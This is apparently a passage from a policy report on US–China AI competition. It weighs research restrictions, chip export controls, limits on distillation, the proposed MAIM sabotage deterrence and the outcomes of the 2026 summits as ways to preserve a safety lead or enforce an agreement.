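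Better methods could change that, so the coalition would also restrict research that makes AI more capable or easier to train. This is the biggest difference from Plan A, which makes research public and mainly controls chips. In the comments on AI Futures Project's announcement, one person argued that someone would eventually discover how to build superintelligence on modest hardware. Another asked how an agreement could survive that, since both governments could then cheat unnoticed. Restricting research makes such a discovery less likely, but detecting an idea is much harder for inspectors than counting chips. Restrictions also make it harder for outsiders to check whether AI is safe.

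| Proposal | What it assumes about cheating | What it assumes about China |
|---|---|---|
| Plan A | Both sides will cheat if they can, but hidden projects will be too small to win for at least a decade | It prefers an enforced tie to losing the race |
| Plan B | There is no agreement to break, but the United States can find and disrupt Chinese projects | It refuses a deal and keeps racing |
| MIRI researchers' halt | Even small clusters and new ideas could become dangerous, so inspectors must watch both | It fears superintelligence enough to give it up for as long as the danger lasts |

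### Weakening a rival that won't agree

The United States has restricted sales of advanced AI chips to China since October 2022. A developer with fewer chips can run fewer experiments, train smaller models and serve fewer users. *Can the US Afford to Pace the Frontier?* (Parrack, 2026) argues that the real American advantage over China is about nine times as much computing power for AI, rather than a lead of a few months. As AI gets better at research, extra chips increasingly work like extra researchers. The United States could then slow down for safety and still speed up if it had to.

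Parrack considers one possible weakness, that China could pool its chips while American companies keep theirs separate. If four American companies each had a quarter of the American total, each would have only 2.25 times the computing power of a single Chinese project.

Anthropic claims that the United States could gain a lead of 12 to 24 months by stopping distillation and closing the loopholes in its export controls. In the running example, a careful developer needs nine months for safety work, so a 12-month lead would be enough, but today's six-month lead would not. The largest gap Epoch AI has measured since 2023 was 14 months, and the average was seven. Most of Anthropic's range is therefore above the largest measured gap, even though chip controls were in force throughout that period.

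Anthropic can reply that the controls have never been tight. For the first year of the controls, Nvidia legally sold China slightly weakened chips, and DeepSeek used some of them to train its models. The Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, put the number of AI chips smuggled into China in 2024 at between 10,000 and several hundred thousand, with a middle estimate of 140,000. In December 2025, President Trump said he would let Nvidia sell its more powerful H200 chip to approved Chinese customers.

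Other evidence suggests that the controls do restrict Chinese developers. DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, said in 2024 that the company's problem was the ban on chips, not a lack of money. China's own factories haven't made up the shortfall. In June 2025 the American official in charge of export controls told Congress that Huawei could make at most 200,000 advanced AI chips that year, while Nvidia makes millions of them.

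The controls have probably given the United States far more computing power than China without giving it a much longer lead. Nobody knows how far behind Chinese models would be without them. If the controls get tighter, a lead of nine months to a year looks plausible, but I would not plan around 24 months.

Gan compares restrictions on chips with restrictions on copying. Each row below shows how long a paused leader would stay ahead and the total risk if it used all that time for safety.

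| Measure | Months to catch a paused leader | Risk of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|
| None | 12.0 | 29% |
| Halve the growth of the follower's research capacity | 13.3 | 24% |
| Cut the speed of the follower's own research by a quarter | 13.5 | 24% |
| Halve what the follower gains by copying | 14.9 | 18% |

Copying looks like the better target here because Gan assumes that it supplies about 80% of the follower's progress at the start. Copying covers much more than distillation, so to halve it a government would also have to stop a large share of what the follower learns from published papers, departing staff and theft. Action against distillation alone would do less but is still worth taking because it puts little burden on the leader.

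Weakening a rival can also make it more dangerous, if it then expects to lose by waiting but still has a fair chance of winning by gambling. In the earlier example, with an enmity of 0.4 and a 10% chance of disaster, a follower that is sure to lose by waiting gambles if the attempt has more than a 15% chance of winning. A rival that has drawn level gambles only if that chance is above 40%. Controls that leave China with a 20% chance could therefore lead it to gamble when it would otherwise have been patient, while controls that leave it with 5% would make it wait. A rival that sees no danger would deploy in either case, so weakening it helps.

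A government that tightens controls should state the conditions under which it would relax them. Roussel's thresholds suggest that a follower becomes less willing to pause as it falls further behind, and in Stafford and Trager's model a leader that is too far ahead loses interest in a deal. Offering to end the controls in exchange for inspections gives China a reason to negotiate, while permanent controls mainly give it a reason to build its own chips.

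### Threatening sabotage

In March 2025, Dan Hendrycks, director of the Center for AI Safety, Eric Schmidt, former head of Google, and Alexandr Wang, then head of Scale AI, proposed a system of deterrence called Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), after the nuclear doctrine of mutual assured destruction. If one state makes an aggressive bid to dominate the world through AI, its rivals sabotage the project before it succeeds. They could start with hidden cyberattacks and, if those failed, bomb the data centers. The three think AI powers are already in this position because such projects are fairly easy to sabotage.

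Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM) appeals to a careful developer's government because it doesn't depend on trust or shared beliefs about AI. Even a rival that dismisses the risk of losing control of AI wants to keep its data centers.

But the government has to know when to strike. Sabotage has to come before the rival finishes, whereas nuclear retaliation follows an attack that everyone can see. A dangerous training run looks much like an ordinary one from outside, and a breakthrough in methods may leave no visible trace. A theft leaves even less time, since in the running example a rival can use the stolen model after two months, and its opponents would have to discover the theft, find the right data centers and disable them before then.

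Sabotage may also only delay the rival. The rival can keep copies of its model in many places and move to other chips. The Stuxnet computer worm, which experts widely attribute to the United States and Israel, destroyed about 1,000 Iranian uranium centrifuges around 2009, and Iran soon replaced them. After Israel bombed an Iraqi reactor in 1981, Iraq started a much larger secret nuclear program. Some historians think the attack made Iraq more determined to get a bomb.

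A nuclear-armed rival may not believe a threat to strike its territory, because a strike could start a war. If it does believe the threat, it has a reason to hide its work, put its data centers underground or attack first. Friedman's objection to the easily destroyed data centers in Plan A applies here too.

MAIM also threatens careful developers. China can't easily tell whether an American company is racing to build superintelligence or is months ahead and spending its lead on safety. It has reason to attack in both cases, and the company that is ahead is the more urgent target. To use its lead without being attacked, that company would need to let its rivals see what it is doing, which would require the inspections that deterrence seemed to make unnecessary.

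The threat looks more useful as a way to enforce an agreement than as a replacement for one. In Gan's example, a cheat that gets caught still gets 1, the payoff from racing. If sabotage reduced that to zero, a 22% chance of getting caught would be enough to deter it, instead of 32%. The time a cheat needs to catch up could then fall to 4.4 months before the agreement failed, instead of 6.9. (This ignores the risk that the sabotage starts a war.)

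### Where US–China talks stand

The United States and China discussed AI at two summits in the autumn of 2026. After the September meeting, the United States announced a regular dialogue on AI and a channel for reporting AI incidents, according to Axios' *U.S. and China agree to 'super intelligence' dialogue amid AI tensions* (September 2026).

In November 2026, Presidents Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen. Trump said they had agreed that some "joint guardrails" were necessary but gave no details, as Catherine Thorbecke reported in *The AI arms race has a new front* (December 2026). According to China's account, the two countries should keep AI "always under human control". The US Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, said the leaders had also agreed that humans must always take part in military decisions made with AI. Voice of America's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* (November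 2026) noted that this agreement did not appear in any written statement released after the talks.

Biden and Xi made an earlier promise that was narrower but clearer. According to the White House's account of their November 2024 meeting, they agreed that humans, not AI, should control the decision to use nuclear weapons.

Nothing announced at the 2026 summits limits how capable AI may become or how fast it may advance. The two sides haven't said they will count each other's chips, admit inspectors or treat any particular act as a violation. A careful developer therefore can't yet cite an agreement as a reason to expect restraint from a Chinese rival. Neither government has publicly offered an agreement with inspections, so a reckless developer can't claim that China has refused one.

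The incident channel may be the most useful result. In Gan's example, a one-month delay in responding to a cheat shortens the agreement from 18.9 months to 14.8. Officials who already know whom to call could reduce that delay, although the channel wouldn't detect cheating by itself.

Alexander estimates that the monitoring technology for Plan A would take one to two years to get ready. Engineers would have to start by 2027 or 2028 for a deal in 2029, probably before either government had decided to sign. They could test the equipment in American data centers first, and American regulators could use it to enforce limits on domestic companies even if China never agreed.
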